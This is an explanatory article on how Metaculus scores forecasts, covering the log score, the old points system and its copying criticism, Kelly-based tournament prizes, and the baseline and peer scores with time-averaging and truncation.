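# How Metaculus scores forecasts: log-based points, baseline and peer scores

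## The log score and the original Metaculus points

Metaculus is a forecasting website that Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded in 2015. People, and more recently AI systems, use it to give probabilities for future events, such as a regulator approving a vaccine by a certain date. Metaculus words each question so that everyone can tell in advance which outcomes would count, and scores the forecasts once the answer is known. It also publishes a Community Prediction for each question, a running median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Until November 2023, the site's main score was called Metaculus points.

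A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The obvious choice is to give forecasters whatever probability they put on the thing that happened: 0.8 for someone who said 80% and was right. An example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows what goes wrong. The question is whether a fair die will land on six, so an informed forecaster believes about 17%. Under the naive rule an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average, and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80. (A flat 0% would do better still, at 0.83.)

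A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, is proper. In the die example, a forecast of 17% scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. In general, someone who believes the probability is x and reports p has an expected score of x ln(p) + (1 − x) ln(1 − p). The slope of that expression, x/p − (1 − x)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = x. For questions about a number or a date, the forecaster draws a probability curve and Metaculus takes the logarithm of its height at the outcome. That height can exceed 1, so these log scores can be positive, while the best possible log score on a yes/no question is 0.

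### Log score or Brier score

The log score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules. The best-known alternative is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The case for the log score is that it distinguishes more sharply between small probabilities. If a forecaster raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% and the event then fails to happen, their log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. Their Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, even though they gave the actual outcome a tenth of the probability they had given it before.

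In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Covid 2/11* (2021), someone speaking for Metaculus made a practical version of this point. A forecaster who picks a hundred questions with near-certain answers, says 1% or 99% on each, and gets a few wrong will still have a very good average Brier score. The log score is less open to this strategy. If three of the hundred go wrong, someone who said 99% throughout gets an average Brier penalty of 0.0295, and someone who said 97%, the right figure, gets 0.0291. Their average log scores are −0.148 and −0.135, so the overconfident forecaster's is about a tenth worse.

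A drawback of the log score is that it has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends this with the example of a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome, goes bankrupt and can no longer bet. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by not accepting forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. On questions with more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened, regardless of how the forecaster divided the rest.

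Every proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for each forecaster, but the choice of rule can change which honest forecaster comes out ahead. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers applied a wide variety of proper rules to forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly from rule to rule.

### Points as a score plus a bet

On an old demonstration page, Metaculus listed aims for its points besides properness. Forecasters as a group should gain when the group is right. A lone dissenter who turns out to be right should gain a lot, while someone who agrees with a strong consensus should gain only a limited amount. One crazy forecast shouldn't change everyone else's scores much.

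Points pursued these aims by adding two quantities together. For a yes/no question with N forecasters, the score at any moment was

S = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

and Metaculus averaged it over the time the question was open.

L is a log score in base 2, measured against a forecast of 50%. If the event happens, L = log2(p / 0.5), and if it doesn't, L = log2((1 − p) / 0.5). A forecast of 50% gives 0, a correct forecast close to certainty gives nearly 1, and there is no limit on the downside. B is a bet against every other forecaster on the question, and runs from −2 to 2. The weights are

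a(N) = 45 + 15 log2(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 30 log2(1 + N/30)

The first forecaster's points on a question depend almost entirely on L, but the bet's weight grows relative to L's as more forecasters join. With 30 forecasters, L has a weight of 60 and the bet has a weight of 30. With 210, both weights are 90, and beyond that the bet has the larger weight.

The bet is between two forecasters, one at p and the other at a lower probability q. The forecaster at p takes the yes side at odds set by q, winning 1 − q if the event happens and losing q if it doesn't. The forecaster at q takes the no side at odds set by p, winning p if the event doesn't happen and losing 1 − p if it does. Metaculus called this "constant pool" betting because the amount at risk and the amount to be won always add up to the same total. Someone who believes the event has probability x expects to gain x − q from the yes side,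 so they do best to forecast above q when x is above q and below q otherwise, which makes the bet proper. A weighted sum of the bet and L, with positive weights, is also proper.

The two forecasters' combined winnings are p − q whether or not the event happens. If it does, for example, they win (1 − q) − (1 − p), which is p − q. Unlike an ordinary bet, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this one lets each forecaster bet at the other's odds, which look generous to them, and Metaculus supplies the extra points. The bet creates more points when the forecasters disagree more.

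Metaculus's own documents differ on the details. The formula above comes from the *Scores FAQ*, which adds that Metaculus replaced the actual spread of other people's forecasts with a smooth fitted curve (a beta distribution) to save computation. On the demonstration page, now marked obsolete, Metaculus describes the live site as using a different bet, "sqrt gain", in which a forecaster on the yes side wins the square root of 1 − q. The multiplier there is log(1 + n/20) instead of the FAQ's log(1 + n/30). The two versions may belong to different periods, but neither version is dated. The examples below use the FAQ's formula.

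### Gaining points on either outcome

Suppose 90 people have forecast on a question, half of them at 10% and half at 90%. The weights are then a = 75 and b = 60. A newcomer forecasts 50%, so L is 0 however the question resolves.

If the event happens, the newcomer wins 0.9 from each person at 10% and loses 0.1 to each person at 90%, for an average of +0.4. If it doesn't happen, the payoffs from the two groups swap and the average is still +0.4. These payoffs range from −1 to 1. Doubling them to fit the FAQ's range of −2 to 2 gives B = 0.8, which contributes 60 × 0.8 = 48 points. The newcomer therefore gains about 48 points either way, despite expressing no view about the event.

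This is a simplified calculation (the fitted curve would shift the numbers), but it shows the mechanism. Other forecasts in front of the same crowd do less well when they are wrong:

| Newcomer's forecast | Points if the event happens | Points if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +48 | +48 |
| 67% | +80 | +3 |
| 90% | +118 | −180 |
| 99% | +134 | −483 |

A forecast between about 33% and 67% can't lose points here. Outside that range, L outweighs the free 48 points if the forecast is wrong, and a forecaster who says 99% and is wrong loses more than 480 points.

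The free points also depend on the crowd being split. If all 90 people forecast 50%, a newcomer who does the same gets nothing. If all 90 forecast 90%, a newcomer who joins them wins nothing from the bet, but gains 64 points from L if the event happens and loses 174 if it doesn't. A gain is not guaranteed, but if 90% is the right probability, the newcomer can expect about 40 points from copying the crowd's forecast.

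### The objection of early 2021

Mowshowitz, who was writing weekly round-ups of Covid news, encountered these payoffs in February 2021. He joined Metaculus to forecast whether US regulators would authorise the Johnson & Johnson vaccine within a week of a scheduled meeting, because he thought the crowd's 90% was much too low. After seeing the points on offer, and even better ones on a second question, he wrote that "this is not how odds work", that the points didn't matter, and that he was probably done with the site. Ross Rheingans-Yoo also wrote about the problem. In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander (2021) explained the case that Mowshowitz and Rheingans-Yoo had made.

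Everyone agreed that the rule was proper. The complaint was about two decisions that properness doesn't affect, whether to forecast on a question at all and how much work to do first. In Alexander's comparison, a person who spends one second on each of a thousand questions ends up with more points than a person who spends an hour researching one. Metaculus therefore gave people a reason to forecast even when they had no special knowledge. On PredictIt, a market where people bet real money, a thousand careless bets would lose a lot of money, so people have a reason not to bet unless they know something the market price doesn't already reflect.

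Alexander overstated parts of this. Under the FAQ's formula, a yes/no question can't pay out to people who are "maximally wrong", though he wrote that some questions did. Someone who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets an L of −5.6 and also loses on the bets. His hasty forecaster, who picks numbers at random, would do badly too. Random forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100% lose about 33 points a question on average when 90 other people all forecast 50%, and gain only about 5 in the evenly split crowd above.

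Copying the Community Prediction takes as little effort as entering a random number, but it draws on everyone else's research. Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that a forecaster could get "decent scores" this way. The objection therefore still applies to copying. A person with no opinions could collect points across the whole site and would then rank far above a careful specialist with a dozen excellent forecasts.

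### Aguirre's reply

Aguirre (2021) answered the critics on 27 February in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*. As Alexander summarised it, he argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, and that a slightly positive-sum rule encourages this because forecasts earn points on average. Being right still earns far more than being wrong, so forecasters also have a reason to try hard. Under a zero-sum rule, the average participant gains nothing by taking on another question, and anyone who expects to do worse than average should stay away.

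When Metaculus replaced its points system in November 2023, it still listed higher scores for people who shared more accurate forecasts among the system's "most appealing properties". It also kept one leaderboard that worked the same way.

Alexander thought copiers did little harm to the forecasts themselves, because entering the existing number leaves it unchanged. In his view, they only made the crowd look more certain than it was, as if a thousand people had independently arrived at 35.8%. That holds as long as copiers keep updating. If they stop, their old numbers slow the median's response to news, though the extra weight on recent forecasts limits the damage. Alexander was partly reassured about the forecasts but still discouraged as a competitor, because careful guesses would earn fewer points than a boring strategy he didn't intend to follow.

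Some commenters on Mowshowitz's post were less troubled. One, who was involved with both Metaculus and Good Judgment, a firm that pays selected "superforecasters", noted that Good Judgment also paid for a mix of participation and performance, so guessing the median earned money there too. Another argument was that a copied forecast carries some information, because it suggests that the forecaster knows nothing that would move them off the consensus. Mowshowitz worried that the site was pursuing the quantity of forecasts for its own sake. He also pointed out that the best way to match the crowd is to wait for other people to forecast first.

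### How high would a copier rank?

Commenters in the thread also disagreed about how many points a forecaster could earn by copying the Community Prediction. The commenter speaking for Metaculus said that someone near the top of the leaderboard was both accurate and highly experienced. Copying, they argued, would earn a fair number of points but not that many, because the relative part of the score becomes dominant as forecasts accumulate. Someone replied with a link to Rheingans-Yoo's worked example and said this was backwards, because the guaranteed gains come from the relative part.

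The FAQ's formula supports the reply. The weight on L grows with N, though more slowly than the weight on the bet. If the crowd is correctly at 90%, copying it earns about 32 points on average with 30 forecasters and about 64 with 930, and the bet adds more when the crowd is split. The copier's share of the available points does shrink, because a forecaster who beats the crowd wins more from the bet as N grows.

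Another forecaster in the same thread cited his own record as evidence. He ranked fifth on questions that had resolved in the previous three months, which he attributed to forecasting on almost all of them. He was about as accurate as the community. On the site's log-score scale, where higher is better, he had averaged −0.072 on 19 yes/no questions, against −0.045 for the community, and 2.35 on 20 numerical questions, against 2.33. He guessed that a bot that copied the Community Prediction as soon as it appeared, and updated every day, would easily make the top three.

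He then found that he could see a larger set of questions if he looked only at the forecasts standing when each question resolved. On those he had beaten the community, by 0.598 to 0.566 on 102 yes/no questions and by 2.95 to 2.86 on 92 numerical ones. He conceded that this weakened his case substantially and lowered his guess to the top ten. His rank evidently reflected skill as well as volume, but one person's record can't show how much each contributed. A commenter suggested a direct test, in which a "ConsensusBot" with its own account would continuously copy the Community Prediction, without counting towards it, to see where it ranked.

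## Baseline and peer scores, and the tournament scores before them

Metaculus had its own reason to run such a test, because its tournaments pay cash prizes and a successful copier would take money from everyone else. In April 2021 it replaced points with a separate tournament rule for dividing those prizes. It later calculated how a copying bot would have done under that rule.

### The tournament rule of 2021

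In *Introducing Fortified Essays & Incentive-Compatible Kelly Strategy for Metaculus Tournaments*, Gaia Dempsey and Wainwright, then Metaculus's chief executive and chief technology officer, explained why points were a poor way to divide a fixed pot. Rescaling everyone's points to add up to the pot makes a proper rule improper. Using only scores that can't go below zero spreads the money too evenly, because the best forecaster gets at most twice as much as someone who always says 50%. They wanted the best forecasters to win hundreds or thousands of times as much as novices.

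The solution came from Kelly betting, the strategy of staking whatever share of your wealth makes it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose every forecaster makes Kelly bets against a market price m. A forecaster who gives the event probability p ends up with p/m times their previous wealth if it happens, and (1 − p)/(1 − m) times if it doesn't. These ratios multiply over many questions, so final wealth is starting wealth times the exponential of a sum of log scores measured against the market. Metaculus could collect ordinary forecasts and pay people as if they had been betting.

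In practice, the rule had three parts. The relative score was a forecast's log score minus that of the median forecast. On a question that resolved Yes, someone at 80% when the median was 40% scored ln(0.8/0.4), or +0.69. Coverage was the share of a question's life during which the forecaster had a forecast standing, averaged over the tournament. The two combined into a quantity called the take:

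take = coverage × exp(sum of relative scores)

Each forecaster's share of the pot was their take divided by the sum of all the takes.

Metaculus (2022) described a hypothetical tournament with three questions and a $1,000 pot. The best forecaster had a total score of 1.85 and coverage of 75%, which gave a take of 4.78 and a prize of $779. Two forecasters with total scores of −0.23 and −0.89 won $108 and $45. A bot that copied the median whenever it was visible won $68.

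### The copying bot and the hidden period

A bot that copied the median always had a relative score of zero, and the exponential of zero is 1, so its take equalled its coverage. That was enough to be competitive, because most people do worse than the median. Metaculus calculated that such a bot would have finished first in the Trade Signal Tournament and won around 15% of the prize pool. If its owner had shared it with ten friends, the copies would almost certainly have won most of the money, since ten bots with the same take as the first would have had about 64% of the pot, provided they didn't move the median.

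In November 2021 Metaculus began hiding the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts, at the start of each tournament question. It also counted coverage only during this hidden period, so a bot that waited for the median to appear had no coverage and won nothing. A bot could still enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy it afterwards. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of the time each question was open would have put such a bot in the bottom half of the field, with very little prize money. Hiding it the whole time would have prevented copying altogether, but Metaculus also wanted to give the public an up-to-date forecast.

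### Distorting a forecast to win a prize

The hidden period did not fix a second problem. Converting a proper score into money can make it improper. Consider a tournament with one question, a median of 50% and a forecaster who believes 60%. An honest forecast of 60% multiplies their prize by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.04. A forecast of 99.9% multiplies it by almost 2 or almost 0, for an average of 1.20. Someone who wants the largest expected prize should therefore exaggerate as much as the site allows.

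Dempsey and Wainwright acknowledged that their rule was nearly proper for a forecaster maximising the logarithm of the prize, but not for one maximising the prize itself. They argued that over enough questions the exaggerators would "probably go bust", leaving the honest forecasters ahead. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* describes a related academic rule that also starts from Kelly bets and isn't proper either.

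Forecasters have a different incentive to misreport their beliefs when only the top few places win anything. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament of five numerical questions under Metaculus's scoring rule. One competitor was a perfect forecaster, who knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer, and the other 30 made errors. When the perfect forecaster reported honestly, it finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Moving the centre of one forecast by 50 units and altering its spread by 12 raised the figure to 16.2%. Altering the spread of two forecasts by 10 units each, without moving their centres, raised it to 17.3%.

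The distortion helps because a forecaster whose predictions resemble everyone else's rarely beats them all, even with better forecasts. An unusual forecast usually loses, but when it wins, few others share the gain. Sempere and Lawsen found that the advantage from distorting one forecast was much smaller with about ten or more questions. Their simulation also assumes that forecasters aim for the top three, which Metaculus's proportional prizes didn't directly reward, though a forecaster might still want the prestige.

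There is some evidence that people do this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) points to misreporting in an annual contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. One remedy Sempere and Lawsen proposed is a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. A forecaster then gains from every improvement in their expected score, even if they are unlikely to finish first.

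### Why Metaculus started again

Metaculus introduced the baseline score and the peer score in November 2023. Sylvain (2023) explained Metaculus's reasons in *Scores and medals*. Most forecasters had negative relative scores because the Community Prediction is so hard to beat. Metaculus said that many of them found this demoralising and that it put people off tournaments. One participant wrote on the blog Entropic Thoughts that the crowd was as good as a superforecaster, so getting above zero practically required being better than an average superforecaster.

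The relative score also made it harder to improve the site. A better method of combining forecasts would make the Community Prediction more accurate and so lower everyone's relative scores. The peer score avoids this by comparing each forecaster directly with the others. Metaculus credited the idea to Nuño Sempere, who had written about the site's incentive problems.

A total of Metaculus points was hard to interpret because the points mixed a comparison with chance and a comparison with other people. The new scores separate the two comparisons. Metaculus multiplied both new scores by 100 because most survey respondents preferred that scale.

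### The baseline score

The baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads its probability evenly over all the outcomes. On a yes/no question, where p is the probability given to what happened, it is

100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

On a multiple-choice question with N options it is

100 × (ln p − ln(1/N)) / ln N

The divisors make a perfect forecast score 100 in both cases. Someone who says 80% on a yes/no question gets +68 if they are right and −132 if they are wrong. If 80% is the correct probability, they average +28. Saying 90% instead would raise the score for being right to +85, but lower the score for being wrong to −232 and the average to +21.

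Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible baseline score on a yes/no question is −897. On a question with eight options, giving 0.1% to the right answer scores −232. The penalty is smaller because the formula divides by ln 8, which is three times ln 2, and because an even split gives the right answer 12.5% instead of the 50% it gets on a yes/no question.

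For numbers and dates, the formula uses f, the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome:

100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2

The baseline b is 1 if the answer must lie within the question's range. It is 0.95 if the range is open at one end and 0.9 if it is open at both, which leaves a 5% chance for an answer beyond each open end. Metaculus chose the 2 in the divisor to give numerical and yes/no questions similar average scores, not for a theoretical reason. As of November 2023, both averages were +13.

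The score depends only on the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome, so probability placed near the outcome earns no credit. In a 2022 example, Metaculus imagined GDP coming in at 2. A forecaster with a narrow curve centred on 2.4 scored worse than one with a wider curve centred on 1.4, because the narrow curve's height was almost zero at 2. Many of the users Metaculus surveyed found this counterintuitive, but opinion on the alternatives was also split, so Metaculus kept the existing method.

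### The peer score

A forecaster's peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and the log score of each other person on the question. An equivalent way to write it is

100 × (ln p − ln G)

where G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to what happened. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.)

Suppose three people forecast 90%, 60% and 30%, and the question resolves Yes. The geometric mean of 60% and 30% is about 42%, so the first forecaster gets 100 × ln(0.90/0.42), or about +75. The table also shows the scores if the question resolves No.

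| Forecast | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +75 | −167 |
| 60% | +14 | +41 |
| 30% | −90 | +125 |

Apart from rounding, each column sums to zero because every difference between two forecasters counts once as a gain and once as a loss. On yes/no questions the limits are ±691. A forecaster at 99.9% would score +691 if everyone else were at 0.1% and the event happened. For numerical questions Metaculus lists limits of ±408. These are half of what the formula gives for the steepest and flattest curves allowed, so Metaculus apparently halves these scores, as it does with baseline scores.

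The median forecaster, at 60%, gains either way. This is why the Community Prediction tends to have a positive peer score even though the average forecaster's is zero. Under the log score, bad forecasts lose more points than good ones gain, so a few bad forecasts lower the average score but barely move the median forecast. The Community Prediction can still have a negative peer score on a question where most people were confidently wrong and a minority was right.

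Because of the same effect, a forecaster can still gain points whatever the outcome, as with the old points. In the earlier example of a crowd split between 10% and 90%, the geometric mean is 30% for either outcome, so a newcomer at 50% gets +51 either way. Those points now come from the other forecasters instead of from Metaculus.

The peer score is also more sensitive to outliers than the relative score. If ten people say 50%, one says 0.1%, and the event happens, each of the ten gets +62 for a forecast no better than a coin toss. With a hundred people at 50%, each would get about +6. Metaculus once listed limiting the influence of a single extreme forecast among the aims of its points. Sempere and Lawsen had described how someone could exploit a comparative score by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts. Everyone else on the question would benefit too, so this works best on questions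 that the cheater's rivals have skipped.

### From scores to rankings

Metaculus adds up baseline scores for one leaderboard, which rewards people who forecast accurately on many questions. It wanted the peer leaderboard to recognise people who research a few questions closely, so it tried averaging the scores. With a plain average, the leaders were people who had forecast on fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. Metaculus then required at least 30 questions, and the leaders were people with 30 to 40. Wherever it set the threshold, the top places went to people just above it, and anyone one question short was excluded.

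Metaculus solved this by averaging over at least 40 questions and giving anyone with fewer a score of 0 for each missing one. Someone who averaged +60 on 10 questions therefore had a leaderboard score of +15, behind someone who averaged +20 on 40.

According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the leaderboard score from 2024 onwards is the sum of a forecaster's peer scores divided by the sum of their coverages. A forecast that stood for half the time a question was open therefore counts half as much in the average as one that stood the whole time. If a forecaster's total coverage is below 30 full questions, Metaculus treats it as 30. The top 1% on each leaderboard get gold medals, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze.

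### Tournament prizes since March 2024

Tournaments kept the relative score for a few months longer. In some of them, one person had won more than 90% of the prize money, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early. Sylvain announced the replacement in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* in March 2024. Forecasters are now ranked by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. They share the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, except that anyone with a negative total wins nothing.

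In Sylvain's example, five people compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. One averages +40 a question, for a total of 1,200, and wins $762. A second also averages +40 but joins halfway through, so they finish with half the total and win a quarter as much, $190. A third averages +10 and wins $48. The other two have negative totals and win nothing.

Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, compared this with several alternatives on data from past tournaments. Prizes proportional to the total score, without squaring, gave everybody a very small share. The old rule gave an average of 41% of the pot to the winner and 61% to the top ten, while squared peer scores gave 21% and 73%. Squared baseline scores gave the winner only 12%. Another defect was that adding five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow would roughly double the prize of a good forecaster who had already answered 30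 questions. Peer scores on such questions are zero, so the prizes stay the same.

Ranking by the sum of scores favours people who answer nearly every question. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot in Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup placed 33rd against 1,130 people. It also placed 33rd against only the 54 who had forecast on more than 75% of the questions, so all 32 people ahead of it were in that group.

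### Copying, choosing and gambling

When Metaculus announced the new scores, a reader asked whether someone could get endless baseline points by entering the Community Prediction on every question. Metaculus agreed that copying would earn a high place on the baseline leaderboard, but said that hidden periods reduced the problem somewhat and that it would act if copying became an issue. One idea was a leaderboard that counted only the last forecast made before the hidden period ended. Another was to exclude forecasts at or very close to the Community Prediction.

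Hidden periods can do little to prevent copying on long questions. In 2023 the default was two to three days, which is less than 1% of a question that stays open for a year. A copier got exactly zero under the relative score, but now gets roughly the Community Prediction's own peer score, which is usually positive. The new tournament rule ignores coverage, so a copier can now sit out the hidden period and remain eligible for prize money. Sylvain weighed the alternatives on five criteria, including simplicity and fairness to latecomers but not resistance to copying.

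The peer leaderboard has a different weakness. A forecaster who has passed the minimum and averages +20 should avoid any question on which they expect less than +20, even if they know more about it than anyone else. If the crowd is at 5% and they are certain the event won't happen, they can gain at most about +5, which would lower their average. Sempere and Lawsen had proved the equivalent result for average Brier scores. A forecaster below the minimum should instead answer any question on which they expect a positive score, because it would replace a zero.

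Metaculus conceded that its averages could discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It suggested letting people decide, irrevocably and before their first forecast, whether a question would count towards their average. That would bring in forecasts that people now withhold, but it would make the leaderboard depend even more on choosing the right questions. Summed baseline scores don't have this problem. A forecaster with the right probabilities expects +92 from a question at 99%, +3 from one at 60% and 0 from one at 50%, so answering never lowers their expected total, although easy questions add far more to it.

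In tournaments, the remaining problem comes from squaring. If a forecaster has a total of T from other questions and scores s on the last one, the expected value of (T + s)² is

T² + 2T × E[s] + E[s²]

where E means the expected value. Honesty maximises E[s]. But E[s²] grows when the forecaster takes bigger risks, and it matters most when T is small.

Suppose everyone else says 50% and the forecaster believes 60%. With T = 100, forecasting 60% honestly gives an expected square of about 10,800, while exaggerating to 80% gives about 13,000. With T = 1,000, exaggerating to 80% reduces the expected square by more than 1%, and the best forecast is about 61%. The incentive to exaggerate never quite disappears, but it is too small to matter for someone with a large lead.

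In 2024 Metaculus called the rule effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters but said that those with scores near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating. The current FAQ omits that warning and describes the rule as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. In a tournament like Sylvain's $1,000 example, the forecaster with T = 100 would gain only about a dollar by exaggerating.

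A later change gives some forecasters more reason to gamble. For tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus doesn't pay prizes below $50 and gives the money to higher scorers instead. The third forecaster in Sylvain's example, who was due $48, would now get nothing, so a slightly reckless forecast that raised the prize to $50 could gain them the full amount. Metaculus has also run a contest with fixed prizes, which Sempere and Lawsen warned about. Scott Alexander's 2024 prediction contest offered prizes from $1,000 for first place down to $200 for fifth. Metaculus noted that its other tournaments divide their prizes in ways that "align with proper scoring rules".

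## Averaging a score over a question's life

The baseline and peer formulas score a forecast at a single moment, but a question can stay open for months and people can change their forecasts during that time. Metaculus therefore calculates a score for every instant between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and averages these scores with equal weight. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. Before someone's first forecast, their score is zero.

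Metaculus gives the example of a yes/no question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster arrives on the second day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 |

The question score is +27, the average of the five numbers. The forecaster did not update on day 4 but still earned +49, because the 70% forecast from the day before still stood. Raising the forecast to 80% on the last day added only about 4 points to the average. The real calculation uses exact times, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts for a twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day.

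Time without a forecast counts as zero, so people who expect a positive score should forecast as early as they can. Under the baseline score, anyone whose probabilities are sound can expect a positive score, because even a forecast of 50% gets zero. Under the peer score, someone who expects to do worse than the others at first has a reason to wait.

Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) presented averaging as a way to reward people for being right for as long as possible, instead of "just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". But a last-minute forecast now had very little effect on the score, so Metaculus considered basing part of the score on the final forecast. Metaculus points later included a 50% bonus for the final forecast on questions that closed before they resolved. Someone who joined just before the close could then earn about a third as much as someone who had held the same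 forecast from the start.

christian (2022), in *Discontinuing the Final Forecast Bonus*, announced the end of the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022. To keep people's averages comparable with their old ones, Metaculus multiplied all points on the affected questions by 1.5. A side effect was that questions resolving early, which had never carried the bonus, became worth more.

### When a question resolves early

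Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. These can resolve Yes at any time but usually can't resolve No until the end. If a question resolves early, Metaculus assigns a score of zero to the time between the resolution and the scheduled close and includes that time in the average. It calls this score truncation.

Truncation can give a good forecast a low score. If a question is scheduled to last four months but resolves after one, a forecaster who had been scoring a steady +60 ends up with +15. Metaculus accepts this because the alternative would reward dishonesty, which it illustrates with the example of Alex, who is forecasting whether they will be fired this year.

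Alex has a performance review this week and thinks there is a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%) and 5% for the other 51 weeks. A dishonest forecast is 99% this week and 5% afterwards. The table shows the baseline scores for both strategies.

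| Outcome | Chance | Honest, no truncation | Dishonest, no truncation | Honest, truncation | Dishonest, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired this week | 20% | −106 | +99 | −2 | +2 |
| Fired at the end of the year | 4% | −328 | −324 | −328 | −324 |
| Not fired | 76% | +92 | +80 | +92 | +80 |
| Expected score | | +36 | +68 | +56 | +48 |

Without truncation, the first week makes up the whole score if Alex is fired that week, but only one fifty-second of it otherwise. A 99% forecast therefore gains many points when it is right and loses few when it is wrong. But 99% is slightly too high. The best first-week forecast without truncation is about 93%, which raises the expected score to +70. With truncation, the first week counts for one fifty-second whatever happens, so an honest forecast gives the best expected score.

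Another way to see this is to treat each day as a separate question with its own proper score. A weighted sum of those scores is still proper if the weights are fixed in advance. It stops being proper if the outcome can change them. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability x, and today's forecast will have weight v if the event happens and weight w if it doesn't. Under either the log score or the Brier score, their best forecast is

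xv / (xv + (1 − x)w)

This equals x when v and w are the same. If v is larger, the forecaster should exaggerate.

The same problem can appear in a ranking even when every individual score is proper. In the *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus imagines ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve No after five years. An optimist predicts 99% on all ten. A week later, five questions have resolved, all of them Yes, and the optimist appears to be an excellent forecaster. Metaculus therefore assigns each question to a ranking period based on its scheduled close and keeps it there even if it closes early, so the five early Yes resolutions and the five later No resolutions count towards the same medal.

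### The rule at Good Judgment Open

The scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, lacked this protection when Sempere and Lawsen analysed it in 2021. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier penalty over time and multiplied it by their participation rate (the equivalent of coverage). But it measured the question's life only up to the resolution. If a question scheduled for 100 days resolved after 10, someone who had a forecast in place for all 10 days had a participation rate of 100% instead of 10%.

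The main example is a question that has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. The first two weeks have a weight of 1 if the answer is Yes and 2/52 if it is No, so the formula above gives a best opening forecast of 74% for someone who believes the chance of Yes is 10%. If they switch to 0% after two weeks, opening at 74% instead of 10% reduces their expected Brier penalty from 0.081 to 0.026.

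Sempere and Lawsen also considered a two-year question that a forecaster thinks has a 1% chance of resolving Yes on the first day. They calculated the best forecast as 99.86%, but they entered 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct answer is about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

It is less clear how much this affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen pointed to a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021, where the crowd's probability was far too high at the start. They didn't think people were exaggerating deliberately. A crowd that simply overestimated the chance of a resignation would have produced a similar curve, so this one question is weak evidence.

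They also quoted a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a site on the same platform, who was more open about it. The question was whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would probably arrive only years later, by which time they would no longer care about their score. Truncation can't make people care about the distant future, but it does reduce the points they get from an early resolution. If a four-year question resolves after three months, a forecaster would get only a sixteenth of the score they had been earning.

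BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the platform for both sites, replied to the critique by discussing how people choose questions, share information and compete for prizes. He did not discuss how the platform treats early resolutions. Neither Good Judgment nor Cultivate Labs appears to have since announced a change to that part of the rule.

### The work of keeping a forecast current

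Another objection to averaging, which truncation doesn't address, is that it rewards people for following the news. Suppose a yes/no question is open for 100 days. One person researches it thoroughly on the first day, correctly concludes that the probability is 70%, and never returns. Another enters 50% without any research. On day 50 a news story nearly settles the question, and the second person moves to 97% or 3%, depending on the story.

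If the story is right, the second person gets a baseline score of +48 whatever the outcome. The researcher gets +49 if the answer is Yes and −74 if it is No, for an expected score of +12. The researcher showed better judgement on the first day, when the question was hard, but the second person had a good forecast standing for the 50 days when it was easy.

People who can't keep updating their forecasts may have a reason to misreport their beliefs. If Alex can forecast only once, an honest 24% left unchanged all year has an expected score of +41, even with truncation, while a forecast of about 5.5% has an expected score of +56. Alex doesn't believe 5.5% on the first day, but if they survive the review, 24% will be much too high for the next 51 weeks. The averaged score is proper for someone who updates whenever their beliefs change, but for someone who doesn't, the best forecast is closer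 to an average of the beliefs they expect to hold later.

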